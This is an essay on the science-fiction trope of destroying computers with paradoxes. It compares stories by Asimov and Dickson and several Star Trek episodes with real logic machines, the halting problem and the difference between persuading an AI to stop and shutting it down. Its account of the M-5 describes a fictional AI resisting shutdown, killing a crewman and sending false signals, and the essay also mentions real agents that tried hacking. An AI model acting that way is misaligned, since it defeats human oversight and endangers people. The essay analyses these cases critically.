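# Crashing a computer with a paradox: the fictional trope, how real AI fails, and what people expect of shutdown

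## What the trope says about stopping a machine

The logic-paradox trope is a story device in which a computer or robot stops, or destroys itself, after someone gives it a paradox, a contradiction or a question with no answer. Science fiction has used it since the 1940s. One of its best-known scenes is in "The Changeling", an episode of the American television series *Star Trek* that first aired on September 29, 1967. A damaged space probe named Nomad is aboard the starship *Enterprise*. It destroys whatever it finds imperfect, and it has spared the crew only because it mistakes their captain, James Kirk, for its creator. Kirk gets Nomad to confirm that its rule has no exceptions. Then he tells it that its real creator is dead, that it mistook Kirk for him and never noticed, and that it has not destroyed itself for being flawed. Nomad can answer only "Error. Error. Error. Examine.", according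 to the dialogue quoted in Eugene Myers and Torie Atkinson's *The Changeling*, published by Reactor. Kirk orders it to execute its prime function, the crew beam it into space, and it blows up.

Read as a lesson about machines, the scene contains three claims:

1. A contradiction halts the machine.
2. The halt is complete and safe.
3. One person talking to the machine can bring it about.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A contradiction might stall a computer that controls a pump but leave the pump running, so the danger would continue after the computer halted. Or a contradiction might reliably crash a system, but only if somebody with access to its code plants it in the right place, so talking to the machine wouldn't stop it.

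The episode is more complicated than the lesson. Kirk and his first officer, Spock, have to rush Nomad off the ship before it explodes, so the halt is safe only because they act in time. Earlier, Kirk blurts out that Nomad's creator is a "biological unit", the kind of thing Nomad considers inferior, but this doesn't crash it. Instead, Nomad goes away to re-evaluate, reads Kirk's medical file, and cuts off the ship's life support.

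### Four kinds of input

Writers have used quite different inputs to reach the same ending, and the differences matter a good deal once the machine is real.

A paradox, in the strict sense, is an argument that starts from premises that look acceptable and reaches a conclusion nobody can accept. The standard example is the liar paradox, which Norton, in *The Liar*, reduces to "This sentence is false." If the sentence is true, then it is false, as it describes itself. If it is false, then its description of itself is correct, so it is true.

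If every sentence is either true or false, then the liar sentence is both. Logicians take this seriously because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains, a single contradiction implies every sentence under many logical theories. Suppose "the door is open" is both true and false. Because it is true, "the door is open or the moon is made of cheese" is also true. But because "the door is open" is also false, the moon must be made of cheese. This is probably the nearest thing in logic to an exploding computer, but it is a fact about which conclusions follow from which premises, not an event. A machine would be affected by it only if it accepted the contradiction as a premise and kept drawing conclusions from it.

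Nobody has to say whether the liar sentence is true or false. Adding a third value, "indeterminate", doesn't solve the paradox because, as Norton shows, the sentence "This sentence is either false or indeterminate" brings it back. The logician Alfred Tarski arranged languages in levels and allowed a sentence to assign truth or falsity only to sentences on a lower level, so nobody can construct the liar sentence. In 1975, Saul Kripke started from plain sentences such as "snow is white" and assigned truth values outward from them, step by step, in a process that never gives the liar sentence a value. Philosophers still argue over how well these solutions fit ordinary speech, but a machine builder only needs the machine to be able to leave a question unanswered.

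Banning the one sentence would not be enough to protect a machine that had to judge every sentence true or false. Norton describes a ring of 99 sentences, each stating that the next is false, with the last stating that the first is false. None of them refers to itself, yet there is no consistent way to label them all true or false. (With an even number of sentences, there is.) Limiting how long the machine may spend on any question would be a better defence than a list of forbidden sentences.

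A plain contradiction is simpler than a paradox. It consists of two statements that cannot both be true, such as "the door is open" and "the door is shut". One of them is wrong, and looking at the door will settle which. Kirk's argument relies on a contradiction, despite the trope's name. He argues that everything in error must be destroyed, that Nomad is in error, and that Nomad must therefore be destroyed. This reasoning is not paradoxical, and it causes a clash only because Nomad also believes that it is perfect. A contradiction guarantees that at least one belief in a set is false, but it does not show which one to reject. Atkinson, in Reactor, asks why Nomad does not assume that Kirk is imperfect and therefore the one in error. That is a good question, especially since Nomad tries this reply a few lines earlier, when it tells Kirk that his data is faulty.

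Goals can conflict without anything being false. "Keep this door shut" and "let every visitor in" are orders, which are neither true nor false, and a machine can follow both until a visitor arrives. It then needs a ranking of the two, which a designer can supply in advance. Without one, the machine may still act, but it may do the wrong thing and show no outward sign of trouble.

The emotional variant of the trope replaces the paradox with love, guilt, grief or poetry. In another *Star Trek* episode, "The Ultimate Computer", an experimental computer called M-5 takes control of the *Enterprise* and attacks other ships. *Episode Review of Star Trek* recounts how its designer, Daystrom, tries to convince it that it has committed a crime, and M-5 responds with justifications. Unlike a paradox, an appeal like Daystrom's can work only if the machine already has an aim of avoiding wrong that outranks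 its other aims.

These inputs were interchangeable in at least one script. In the original draft of "The Changeling", according to Reactor, Kirk defeats the probe by feeding it all the literature in the ship's computer, and the illogic makes it destroy itself. The writers later changed the input but kept the self-destruction.

### Programs, neural networks and language models

The effect of any of these inputs depends on the kind of machine that receives it. A program, in the older sense, is a list of instructions that a person writes and a computer carries out, such as opening a valve if the temperature passes 80 degrees. The computer does not check whether the instructions make sense together unless one of them is to check. If one line opens the valve and the next closes it, the valve opens and then closes. Nomad, which has a single rule with no exceptions, is a dramatist's version of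 such a program. The large difference is that Nomad can follow an argument about its own rule.

Real conversational programs were much simpler. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by finding patterns in what the user typed and substituting other words. Anyone who typed the liar sentence into such a program would have received a rearrangement of it or a stock reply, because pattern substitution doesn't involve judging what is true. Only the users became emotionally involved, holding very personal conversations with ELIZA and even asking Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

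The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary software, which follows hand-written instructions, from most current AI, which learns from data. These newer systems consist of neural networks, which are large collections of small computing units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", combines the results, and passes on a single number. If a unit's inputs are 2 and 3 and its weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 1 − 3, or −2. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, across an enormous number of examples.

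After training, a network's weights ordinarily stay fixed, and every input goes through the same layers of arithmetic. A paradox enters as numbers, just as a recipe does, and other numbers come out. Engineers do not write a rule into the network that makes it halt on a contradiction. The network may well have learned to respond to contradictions in a particular way, but that would have to be tested.

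A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, a word or a part of one. In English most tokens are close to whole words, while the German *Trägheit* ("inertia") takes three. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for". It does not look up an answer. It computes a probability for each possible next token:

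| Possible next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| all | 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 |
| your | 0.15 |
| that | 0.08 |

The software then picks one, often the most probable, and adds it to the text. If it picks "all", it runs the longer text through the network again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The same loop produces answers to questions because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

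A language model normally stops generating text when it produces a special token that marks the end of the response. This happens routinely, and afterward the weights are unchanged and the system is ready for the next message. If someone types a paradox and sees a short answer followed by silence, the reply has finished, but the model has not broken down like the computers Kirk defeats.

Agents complicate this. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running programs or sending messages, over many steps. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the technical change is small, since designers add a set of actions to the tokens the model can generate. In one common design, the model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result as more text, and repeats this until the task is done. The practical change is much larger. Under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore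 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent may create files, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents, with little to no human oversight. Ending an agent's current reply does not delete the files or recall the messages, and work it has delegated to other agents can continue after it stops.

### Misaligned AI and the ways a machine stops

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and they add that whose intentions count depends on the context. The definition doesn't require malice, feelings or a malfunction. Nomad, for example, merged after an accident with an alien probe that sterilised soil samples, and their two missions combined into a new one, which it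 carries out very competently. On a smaller scale, real misaligned agents have already attempted to hack government websites and outside companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

A running AI system can stop in three ways. It can break down, when a fault ends or freezes its operation. It can agree to stop, when it acts on a request or an argument. Or it can be shut down, when someone outside issues a command that the surrounding software carries out regardless of what the AI generates, cuts its power or network connection, or withdraws access to the system. "Kill switch" is the popular and legislative name for a means of emergency shutdown prepared in advance.

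These three ways of stopping a machine depend on different things. A breakdown depends on an unintended flaw that the next version may not have, and it leaves the machine in a state no one chose. Agreement depends on the system's willingness to comply, which is in doubt when the system is misaligned. Shutdown depends on people having access to the right equipment and using it in time. It is not guaranteed to work, and engineers and theorists have argued since 1951 about whether a capable machine might interfere. But people can design and rehearse a shutdown without first having to persuade the machine.

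Shutting a system down is easy to confuse with getting it to agree to stop, since both may begin with a person typing "stop". The person has shut the system down if the operating software ends the process when it receives that word, but has made a request if the word merely becomes part of the text that a language model reads.

Nomad's last minute involves all three. The probe seems to falter under Kirk's argument, which looks like a breakdown. It then destroys itself as its own rule demands, which looks more like agreement, and Myers reads it that way. Meanwhile the crew put it off the ship, which is intervention from outside. In the story, Kirk's argument gets the credit. The trope usually works this way, presenting a breakdown or the machine's agreement as if either were as dependable as shutdown.

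No known study isolates the effect of this trope on what people believe about stopping an AI. Gizmodo calls tricking a sinister computer into defeat by its own logic an "all-time classic Star Trek trope", which suggests that viewers are familiar with the device, but they can know it without believing it would work. Someone who expects a contradiction to crash an AI could have got the idea from television, from an office computer that froze on bad input, or from an engineer who explained infinite loops. To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask people where their belief came from or, better, run an experiment that compares people who have just watched such a scene with people who have not.

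## Stories in which talk destroys the machine, 1941 to 1969

### Two stories from one magazine

Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in May 1941. Schlock Value's *Monkey Wrench* (2019) reports finding no earlier example of the trope, but also no confirmation that this one was the first. The story's robot, Herbie, can read minds because of an unknown fault in its assembly. Like Asimov's other robots, it follows the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Herbie can see hurt feelings and counts them as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. It tells Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, that the colleague she loves also loves her, and she destroys it when she learns the truth.

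In the version that Asimov printed in *I, Robot* (1950), Calvin does so by asking Herbie, in front of her colleagues Lanning and Bogert, what went wrong in its assembly. Herbie knows the answer and both men want it, but hearing it would hurt them because a machine would have solved a problem that they could not. Keeping quiet would also hurt them, because they would know that Herbie was withholding the solution. Lanning offers to leave the room, but Herbie objects that the men would still know where the solution came from. Calvin walks towards the robot, repeating the two halves of the dilemma until it screams and collapses. She tells the others that it is "not dead -- merely insane" and will never speak again.

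This is a goal conflict, since Calvin tells Herbie nothing false or self-contradictory. Both duties come from the same law, one from the ban on causing harm and the other from the ban on allowing it. With only the first ban, Herbie could have stayed silent. Asimov later wrote about robots with only that ban in "Little Lost Robot", another story in the book. A research base orders them because its ordinary robots keep dragging staff out of radiation that is harmless in short doses. The staff had tried arguing with the ordinary robots, but this failed because the robots replied that a man might forget the time and stay too long.

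Herbie survives an earlier conflict a few minutes before the breakdown. Bogert and Lanning both demand to know whether Lanning has resigned. Bogert hopes that he has, so either answer would hurt one of them, and Herbie goes quiet. When Bogert asks whether it can still speak, it says that it can. Breaking Herbie takes a leading expert who knows which law to exploit and keeps pressing. She does it for revenge, though Herbie had meant to be kind. Most later writers used the device against machines that were killing or enslaving people, which makes the person doing the talking much easier to like.

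Gordon Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench" (*Astounding*, August 1951) uses a paradox. In the icy mountains of Venus, a computer called the Brain runs a weather station and keeps it warm enough to live in. Its operator, Burke, boasts that it can never break down. It has twenty banks of circuits, and when a problem is too large for one bank, that bank borrows idle ones. Burke concedes that a strange enough problem might occupy all twenty and crowd out its other work, but he thinks the Brain would eventually solve it. A visiting lawyer, Cary, bets that he can disable it. He goes to the microphone and tells the Brain to reject what he is saying, because "all the statements I make are incorrect".

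The Brain keeps working on the sentence instead of burning out, and it has no circuits left for the heating. Burke grows angrier as Cary explains the trick because, according to Schlock Value, both men are now going to freeze. So by 1951 a writer had already shown a paradox stopping a computer and killing the man who used it. The reviewer asks why they can't reboot the Brain, as he would his own computer, and the ending depends on nobody having thought of that.

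Cary's sentence is also a weaker paradox than the plot needs. If he has ever said one correct thing, his claim that all his statements are incorrect is false, and the Brain can reject it and continue working. To prevent this, he would have had to refer only to the sentence he was speaking. A real logic machine had oscillated over a paradox in 1947, but it is unclear whether Dickson had heard of it.

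### Kirk's four machines and one question

"Does not compute" has become a stock phrase for a machine that meets a contradiction, but the machines survive in the two American programmes that popularised it. In the comedy *My Living Doll*, which began in 1964, an android named Rhoda says it when people give her contradictory information, usually about human behaviour. When she understands, she sometimes says "that does compute". In *Lost in Space*, which began in 1965, the Robot says it and stops working until somebody gives it a more logical command. This is a spoken error message, and it is closer to how real computers of the period handled bad input than anything in *Star Trek*.

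How often Captain Kirk talked a machine to death depends on who is counting. Schlock Value puts it at seven times in the whole series. *The Ultimate Computer (episode)*, a fan encyclopedia's entry on the March 1968 episode, makes that one the fourth. These are the four on its list:

| Episode | What the machine is for | What it hears | Kind of input | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Return of the Archons" (February 1967) | Landru must protect "the Body", the society it controls | Its control is killing the Body, so it is the evil that it must destroy | Contradiction | Blows up |
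| "The Changeling" (September 1967) | Nomad must destroy whatever is in error | Nomad itself has made errors | Contradiction | Blows up in space |
| "I, Mudd" (November 1967) | A planet of androids serves humans and now plans to control them | Everything Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd says that he is lying | Liar paradox | The coordinating android seizes up |
| "The Ultimate Computer" (March 1968) | The M-5 must run a starship and protect human life | It has committed murder | Contradiction, with guilt | Shuts itself down |

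Only "I, Mudd" uses a true paradox. In the other three, Kirk learns the machine's duty and argues that the machine is violating it. Landru, for example, is a computer that has kept a planet's people docile for thousands of years. After it disables Kirk's and Spock's weapons, they question it and argue that the society is dying because its people lack freedom and creativity, and that Landru is the cause. *Kirk Your Enthusiasm (5)* (Rowland, 2012) calls Kirk the greatest "Computer Admonisher" of all, which is about right because he scolds machines more than he puzzles them.

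An argument like this is easier to resist than a paradox, because Kirk supplies one of its premises. Landru accepts a rule about the good of the Body, and Kirk adds that this good includes creativity. A computer that had suppressed creativity for millennia could have been expected to dispute that premise, and the scene works only because Landru accepts it so quickly.

The crew in "I, Mudd" try several ways to confuse the androids, including acting out nonsense. Spock tells one android that he loves her, then tells an identical one that he hates her because she is identical, and both freeze. Finally, Kirk tells Norman, the android that coordinates the rest, that everything the swindler Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then announces that he is lying, and Norman reasons aloud in a circle until smoke comes from his head. Unlike the Brain, Norman can't easily escape the contradiction. He could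 reject Kirk's claim about Mudd, but "I am lying", if it refers to itself, is still the liar paradox. By the end of the episode, the androids are working again under new programming.

British television showed "The General", an episode of *The Prisoner*, on November 3, 1967, the same day "I, Mudd" first aired in the United States. Number Six, a former secret agent, is held captive in a seaside village whose rulers have a computer, the General, that can supposedly answer any question. As they are about to ask it who has betrayed them, Number Six proposes a question that it cannot answer and types "Why?" The General smokes and explodes. Its inventor dies trying to disconnect it, and another man dies trying to save the inventor.

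"Why?" is unanswerable mainly because it is incomplete, and the obvious response would be "Why what?" It contains no contradiction or conflict between goals. The scene makes more sense as a comment on the village, whose rulers use the computer to teach people facts in bulk and do not encourage questions.

### Poetry and love

In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), a computer called Alpha 60 runs a city on strict logic. The authorities have outlawed emotion, and they execute a man for weeping when his wife died. A secret agent, Lemmy Caution, answers the computer's questions with talk of love and poetry. Later he sets it a riddle about something that never changes by night or day, and tells it that finding the answer would make it his equal and so destroy it. Alpha 60 breaks down, and the citizens who depended on it stagger along the corridors. Caution also shoots the computer's designer.

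Godard doesn't explain why Alpha 60 fails. One reading is that it can understand the riddle's answer only by coming to feel something, and that this makes it fail because a machine with feelings could not go on running Alphaville. Another is that it overloads because it cannot find the answer. The film supports either reading.

In "Requiem for Methuselah", a *Star Trek* episode from February 1969, nobody is trying to stop the machine. Rayna is an android made by an immortal man named Flint to be his companion. She falls in love with Kirk, the two men fight over her, and she collapses and dies. According to the introduction to *Interview with Louise Sorel*, the actress who played her, Rayna "couldn't choose between them, which destroyed her". Spock explains that she could not bear to hurt either man.

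Rayna faces the same predicament as Herbie did twenty-eight years earlier, with love in place of the First Law. Her conflict is emotional and his is logical, but both break down because they must avoid hurting two people and have no option that spares both. Either would have survived with a ranking of the two people or permission to do the least harm available. The audience is meant to see Herbie's collapse as exposing a design flaw and Rayna's as proof that she had become human.

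Of these nine stories, only "The Monkey Wrench" and "I, Mudd" depend on the liar paradox or something close to it. In four others, "Liar!" and every *Star Trek* episode in the table except "I, Mudd", a character uses the machine's own rule against it. "Logic-paradox trope" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for what these writers usually wrote. However, these are only nine well-known stories, and a count of the pulp magazines might come out differently.

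### How the M-5 stops

"The Ultimate Computer" is the best episode for comparing talk with a switch, because the crew try the switch first. The M-5 is on trial, running the *Enterprise* for a set of war games, when it destroys an unmanned freighter that posed no threat, and Kirk orders the test to end. Myers and Atkinson's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) and the encyclopedia entry both follow what happens next:

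1. The bridge crew try to take back manual control, and the controls do not respond.
2. Kirk walks up to the M-5 to switch it off, and a force field throws him back.
3. An engineer named Harper moves in to cut its power. The M-5 connects itself directly to the ship's engines with a beam, which kills him and gives the computer far more power than before.
4. Spock and the chief engineer, Scott, disrupt the navigation circuits by hand and briefly believe that they have succeeded. In fact the M-5 has moved its commands to other circuits and, as Memory Alpha describes, kept sending false signals through the original ones.

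The M-5 then mistakes the war games for a real attack. It kills everyone aboard the starship *Excalibur*, and the commander of the other ships, Commodore Wesley, gets permission to destroy the *Enterprise*. Daystrom, who designed the M-5, then becomes the first person to try reasoning with it, but he ends up raving about his own career, so Spock knocks him out.

Kirk asks the M-5 why it must survive, and it answers that it will protect people by taking over their dangerous work. When he asks whether it must survive by murder, it replies that it cannot murder, because "Murder is contrary to the laws of man and God." He points to the *Excalibur*, where nobody is left alive, and asks what the penalty for murder is. The M-5 accepts that the penalty is death, says "This unit must die", and shuts down.

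The third step is the weak one. The M-5 has just told Kirk that the ships attacked it, and killing an attacker in self-defence is not ordinarily murder. A computer built only to win the argument would have repeated this. The M-5 concedes because, as Daystrom has revealed by then, he built it by copying "engrams", or memory patterns, from his own brain, and his conscience seems to have come with them. In TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, Daystrom says that killing breaks the civil and moral laws people have lived by for thousands of years, and the M-5's remark about the laws of man and God expresses much the same idea. TrekToday's *The Ultimate Computer* also describes the machine as dying by Daystrom's ethical beliefs.

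Critics disagree about what kind of victory this is. Myers, in *Star Trek Re-Watch*, is surprised that Kirk uses logic to outthink an illogical machine. The official synopsis on TrekCore describes a penitent computer attempting suicide, and the encyclopedia entry mentions sadness in its voice. Guilt explains the outcome better than logic, because the M-5 had a good reply to the logic alone, and guilt gave it a reason not to look for one. The method would be hard to reuse, since it requires a designer with a conscience and a machine that inherited it. According to Spock, the same copying gave the M-5 its instinct for self-preservation, so what let Kirk talk it into stopping had probably also made it resist being switched off.

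Talk alone doesn't disable the M-5, either. The computer punishes itself by dropping the ship's shields, which leaves the *Enterprise* and everyone aboard open to the attacking fleet. Persuasion has ended its resistance, but Spock and Scott still disconnect it by hand, as they had been trying to do for half the episode, so that it cannot resist again. Scott can restore the shields but not communications, so Kirk leaves the shields down and gambles that Wesley will not fire on a defenceless ship. Great Books Guy (2022) credits the outcome to "a bit of luck and human ingenuity".

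Atkinson asks why nobody thought of talking to the M-5 before it attacked the other ships. A partial answer is that Kirk doesn't learn about the engrams until the manual override has failed, so he had no reason before then to think the machine had a conscience to appeal to. A better answer may be that the story needs the switch to fail first. "Fantastic machine, the M-5. No 'off' switch", the ship's doctor, McCoy, remarks as it chases the freighter. The Brain on Venus has no restart, and Landru disables the weapons that might have destroyed it. In each case the writer has removed the ordinary way of stopping the machine, and the characters stop it by talking instead.

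### Why the device suited television

Money is the best-documented reason. Laurence Wolfe, a mathematician, submitted the script for "The Ultimate Computer" unsolicited. The producer, John Meredyth Lucas, bought it because he could film it quickly and cheaply on the existing *Enterprise* sets, according to the encyclopedia entry, which credits the book *These Are the Voyages*. Filming took six working days in December 1967, the first three entirely on the bridge. Television people call this kind of episode a "bottle show". The m0vie blog notes that the episode also had a small guest cast and fewer extras than usual. James Doohan, who already played Scott, voiced the computer, so the production didn't need another actor for the part.

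Lucas had also written "The Changeling", which likewise stays on the ship except for shots of space. A captain arguing with a machine is about the cheapest climax to film, and Lucas, having written one such scene, had good reason to buy another. But the documented reason is about sets, and the M-5 could have been defeated in a different way on the same sets. "The Return of the Archons" and "I, Mudd" needed planet settings and many people or androids, so saving money cannot explain the device in all four episodes.

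The device also made for a quick ending, though this is an inference from the episodes themselves. The final act of "The Ultimate Computer" has to fit in the attack on the fleet, Daystrom's breakdown, Kirk's argument and Wesley's decision to hold fire. This takes only a few minutes because the computer finds itself guilty and shuts itself down as punishment. Kirk also doesn't have to kill something that can talk. The series was episodic, so the ship and its captain had to be ready for another story the following week, which would have been harder to arrange after a long struggle to retake the *Enterprise* deck by deck.

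The production history gives some support to reading the ending as a victory for human judgment. Wolfe's script concentrated on Daystrom and his computer, and the m0vie blog (2015) describes Kirk and his crew as pushed to its edges. D.C. Fontana rewrote it around Kirk's fear that a machine would replace him, which *Star Trek Re-Watch* describes as her comment on mechanisation and lost jobs in the late 1960s. In her version, the M-5 outperforms the crew in a practice battle, and Wesley then calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", naval slang for a part with no purpose. Kirk defeats the M-5 by talking, which it has not already done faster than he can, whereas beating it with a better weapon would have proved very little about the need for a human captain.

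The rest is interpretation. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, a critical essay hosted by the University of Southern California, treats the episode as a "humanist critique" of computing, in which the machine fails through literal-mindedness and Kirk succeeds through intuition. TrekToday considers it a victory for McCoy in his long argument with Spock over illogical humans and rational computers. McKee's *Malfunction and Transcendence* (2023) takes a more theological view and compares a malfunction to a fall from "programmed grace". Its examples of machines that become villains when something disrupts their programming include Nomad and the M-5. This view would help explain why Kirk so often quotes a machine's rule back to it, since he would be calling a servant back to its orders, even if obeying them meant its destruction.

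The M-5 fits the humanist reading less neatly than critics suggest. It is part human, and the human part deceives the crew and fights for its life before it repents. Kirk's best judgment in the episode is about another person, Wesley, whom he knows well enough to trust with an undefended ship. Spock grants only that computers are more efficient than human beings, "not better". Less than a month after the broadcast, *2001: A Space Odyssey* reached cinemas with HAL 9000, a computer that pleads for its life while an astronaut disconnects it by hand.

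## What contradictions did to real computers, 1947 to the 1980s

The closest real counterpart to these scenes dates from 1947, when two Harvard undergraduates, Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, built a machine to do their logic homework. Their course had them work out one truth table after another. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for a set of statements, and shows whether a longer statement made out of them is true in each case. Two statements have four combinations, and twelve have 4,096. According to Berkeley (1949), in *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, the students spent about $150 on materials, much of it war surplus, and built the machine in a metal box 30 inches long. The machine had 85 relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens or closes.

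### The Kalin-Burkhart machine

The user set up a statement on dials, and the machine went through the truth table at about half a second per line. Red lights showed the combination being tested, and a yellow light came on if that combination made the statement true. Berkeley gives the example of a company's insurance rules. A manager had worked out that there were five possible kinds of uninsured employee. The machine found a sixth, someone who was eligible and would need a medical examination but had not applied.

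Certain types of paradox made the machine switch rapidly back and forth between true and false, according to the science writer Martin Gardner in *Logic Machines and Diagrams* (1958). Kalin described one case to Burkhart in a 1947 letter, guessing that it might be a version of Russell's paradox and adding that "it makes a hell of a racket". (Russell's paradox concerns the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not.) *Logic Machines*, a chapter of the history *Computing Before Computers*, also describes lights that alternated between true and false. It credits the machine with establishing that a paradox has no settled truth value. That seems too generous, because the lights showed only that a circuit could not settle, and a wiring mistake could have had the same effect.

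Neither account gives Kalin's settings, but Berkeley's description of the dials suggests how Kalin could have done it. The machine had eleven units for computing connectives such as "and" and "or". Each could take its inputs from basic statements or from other units, and each had a switch that reversed its result. Unit 1 takes an input from unit 2 in one of Berkeley's worked problems, and unit 2 takes one from unit 1 in another. If someone made both connections at once, set both units to "and", and fixed their remaining inputs at "true", each unit would pass on what it received. Flipping one reversing switch would then make unit 1 receive the opposite of its own result.

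A single relay is enough to show what happens next. Its coil gets its current through a contact that the coil itself pulls open:

1. The contact is closed, so current flows through the coil.
2. The coil becomes a magnet and pulls the contact open.
3. The open contact cuts off the current, and the magnetism fades.
4. A spring closes the contact, and the current flows again.

If each movement takes five thousandths of a second, the contact opens and closes a hundred times a second, which makes a loud noise. Old electric doorbells work the same way, with a small hammer attached to the moving part.

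In symbols, the relay's state x has to satisfy x = not x. Berkeley writes true as 1, false as 0, and "not x" as 1 − x, so the equation becomes x = 1 − x. Its only solution is ½, and a relay has no half-closed position. But the equation leaves out time. The relay's *next* state is 1 minus its *present* state, so it alternates between 1 and 0. This is not a contradiction, because the contact is never open and closed at the same moment.

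The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point about Russell's paradox in *Cybernetics* (1948). He expected a machine to answer it with "yes", "no", "yes", "no" without end, and he resolved the paradox by attaching to each statement the time at which someone asserts it. Gregory Bateson, in *The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication* (1964), observed that a computer with a paradox in its program "merely oscillates" rather than vanishing as a refuted argument does in logic.

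Even oscillation depends on the hardware. *Self-referential logic via self-referential circuits* (2017) shows the electronic version, an inverter connected to itself. An inverter outputs a high voltage when it receives a low one, and the reverse. A real inverter can also handle voltages in between, and a single one connected to itself will often settle at about the midpoint, the ½ that the relay could not reach.

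Gardner doesn't record how Kalin stopped the noise. A circuit like this wouldn't stop by itself, because each of its two states leads to the other. Somebody had to change a setting or cut the power, and Berkeley lists a stop button among the controls. The machine evidently survived, since Burkhart still owned it when Gardner wrote about it a decade later.

An ordinary contradiction would not have made the machine oscillate. If the user had entered "A and not A", it would have gone through the table as usual with its yellow light off. In fiction, Kirk usually defeats computers with contradictions, so only "I, Mudd", with its liar paradox, has much in common with what happened at Harvard.

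No known source connects the Harvard machine with the stories. Asimov published "Liar!" six years before the machine was built. Dickson published "The Monkey Wrench" four years after it was built, so he could have read Berkeley's book, but there is no evidence that he did. According to *Martin Gardner & Logic*, Gardner's first article on logic machines appeared in March 1952, seven months after Dickson's story, so Dickson can't have got the idea from him.

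### What a stored program can do with a contradiction

General-purpose computers soon made such machines unnecessary. In 1960, as *Logic Machines* recounts, Hao Wang programmed an IBM 704 to test 220 theorems of logic in under three minutes. A general-purpose computer stores both its instructions and its data in memory as numbers, and how a contradiction affects it depends on the program.

A computer usually just stores a contradiction. "This sentence is false." takes up 23 characters of memory, like any other sentence of that length. Programs that calculate with logic can store contradictions too. In a notation that Gardner describes, each statement becomes a row of digits, with a 1 for each line of the truth table where the statement is true. For a table with two basic statements, A is 0101 and "not A" is 1010. To find where both are true, the computer multiplies the digits in matching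 positions. It gets 0000, which means that no line of the table fits both statements, then saves the result and goes on to the next problem.

A program can also loop, repeating the same instructions without end. This happens if a programmer tells the computer to keep replacing x with "not x" until x stops changing. A more familiar example was dividing by zero on a motorized desktop calculator. Many of these machines divided by repeated subtraction, so they kept subtracting zero until the user stopped them. On the large shared computers of the 1960s, a clock regularly interrupted the running program to let another use the processor, so one person's loop did not stop everyone else's work. Home computers around 1980 often lacked this protection, and a loop could freeze the whole machine until its owner pressed a key or a reset button, or switched it off.

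The remaining possibility is that other code handles the error. When a program tries to divide by zero, the processor can interrupt it and jump to instructions a programmer has written for that case. These might print a message, substitute another value or end the program. In the 1960s, IBM's programming language PL/I had a command that let programmers specify what should happen after a division by zero. If they specified nothing, the system typically ended the program and started the next one.

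### Turing's halting result

Alan Turing's paper "On Computable Numbers" (1936) led to the result that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This might seem to give the trope some mathematical support, because a program stuck in an endless loop never stops.

The proof resembles the liar paradox. If such a method existed as a program called Checker, a programmer could write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if Checker answers "stops" and stopping if it answers "loops". When Contrary is given its own text, whatever Checker answers about Contrary will be wrong, so a Checker that is always right cannot exist.

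No computer crashes in this argument. The contradiction disproves only the assumption that someone had written a perfect Checker. A programmer could build a real Contrary around an imperfect Checker. Contrary would either stop or loop, like any other program, and Checker would give a wrong answer or none.

*Logic Machines* points out that in practice the result limits how well anyone can predict how long a computation will take or diagnose programming errors systematically. But it rules out only a method that works for every program, and programmers can often prove that a particular program will stop. An operator can end infinite loops without a proof by cancelling every job after ten minutes, though this will also cancel some jobs that would have finished.

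### One contradiction and any conclusion

Contradictions were a more serious problem for programs that reason from stored facts. Logicians call the rule that a contradiction implies every statement the principle of explosion. Let P be "the pump is on" and Q be "the tank is empty". If one sensor shows that the pump is on and another shows that it is off, the derivation takes four lines:

1. P (from one sensor)
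2. Not P (from the other sensor)
3. P or Q (from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either half is)
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, because one half must be true and it is not P)

Neither sensor has anything to do with the tank, and the same four lines would also prove that the tank is full. A program that reasoned like this would answer yes to every question rather than smoke or fall silent. An operator who asked only "Is it safe to open the tank?" might not notice anything wrong.

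Some real methods of automatic proof are vulnerable to this problem. In resolution, which John Alan Robinson published in 1965, a program proves a statement by adding its opposite to the known facts and searching for a contradiction. If the facts already contradict each other, the search may find that contradiction instead, and the program will count the statement as proved. Simpler programs mostly avoided the problem because they could not derive line 3. A program with a fixed list of if-then rules draws only the conclusions in those rules, so contradictory facts might lead it to one wrong answer but not to every possible answer.

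Gardner had already imagined a machine that would display a contradiction instead of reasoning from it. Each statement would have a red bulb for true and a green bulb for false, and both would light up if the premises contradicted each other. The philosopher Nuel Belnap worked out a logic with the same four possibilities in "A Useful Four-Valued Logic" (1977), intending it for computers that receive information from several sources:

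| Information received about a statement | Belnap's value | Bulbs lit |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is true | True | Red |
| Only that it is false | False | Green |
| That it is true and that it is false | Both | Red and green |
| None | Neither | None |

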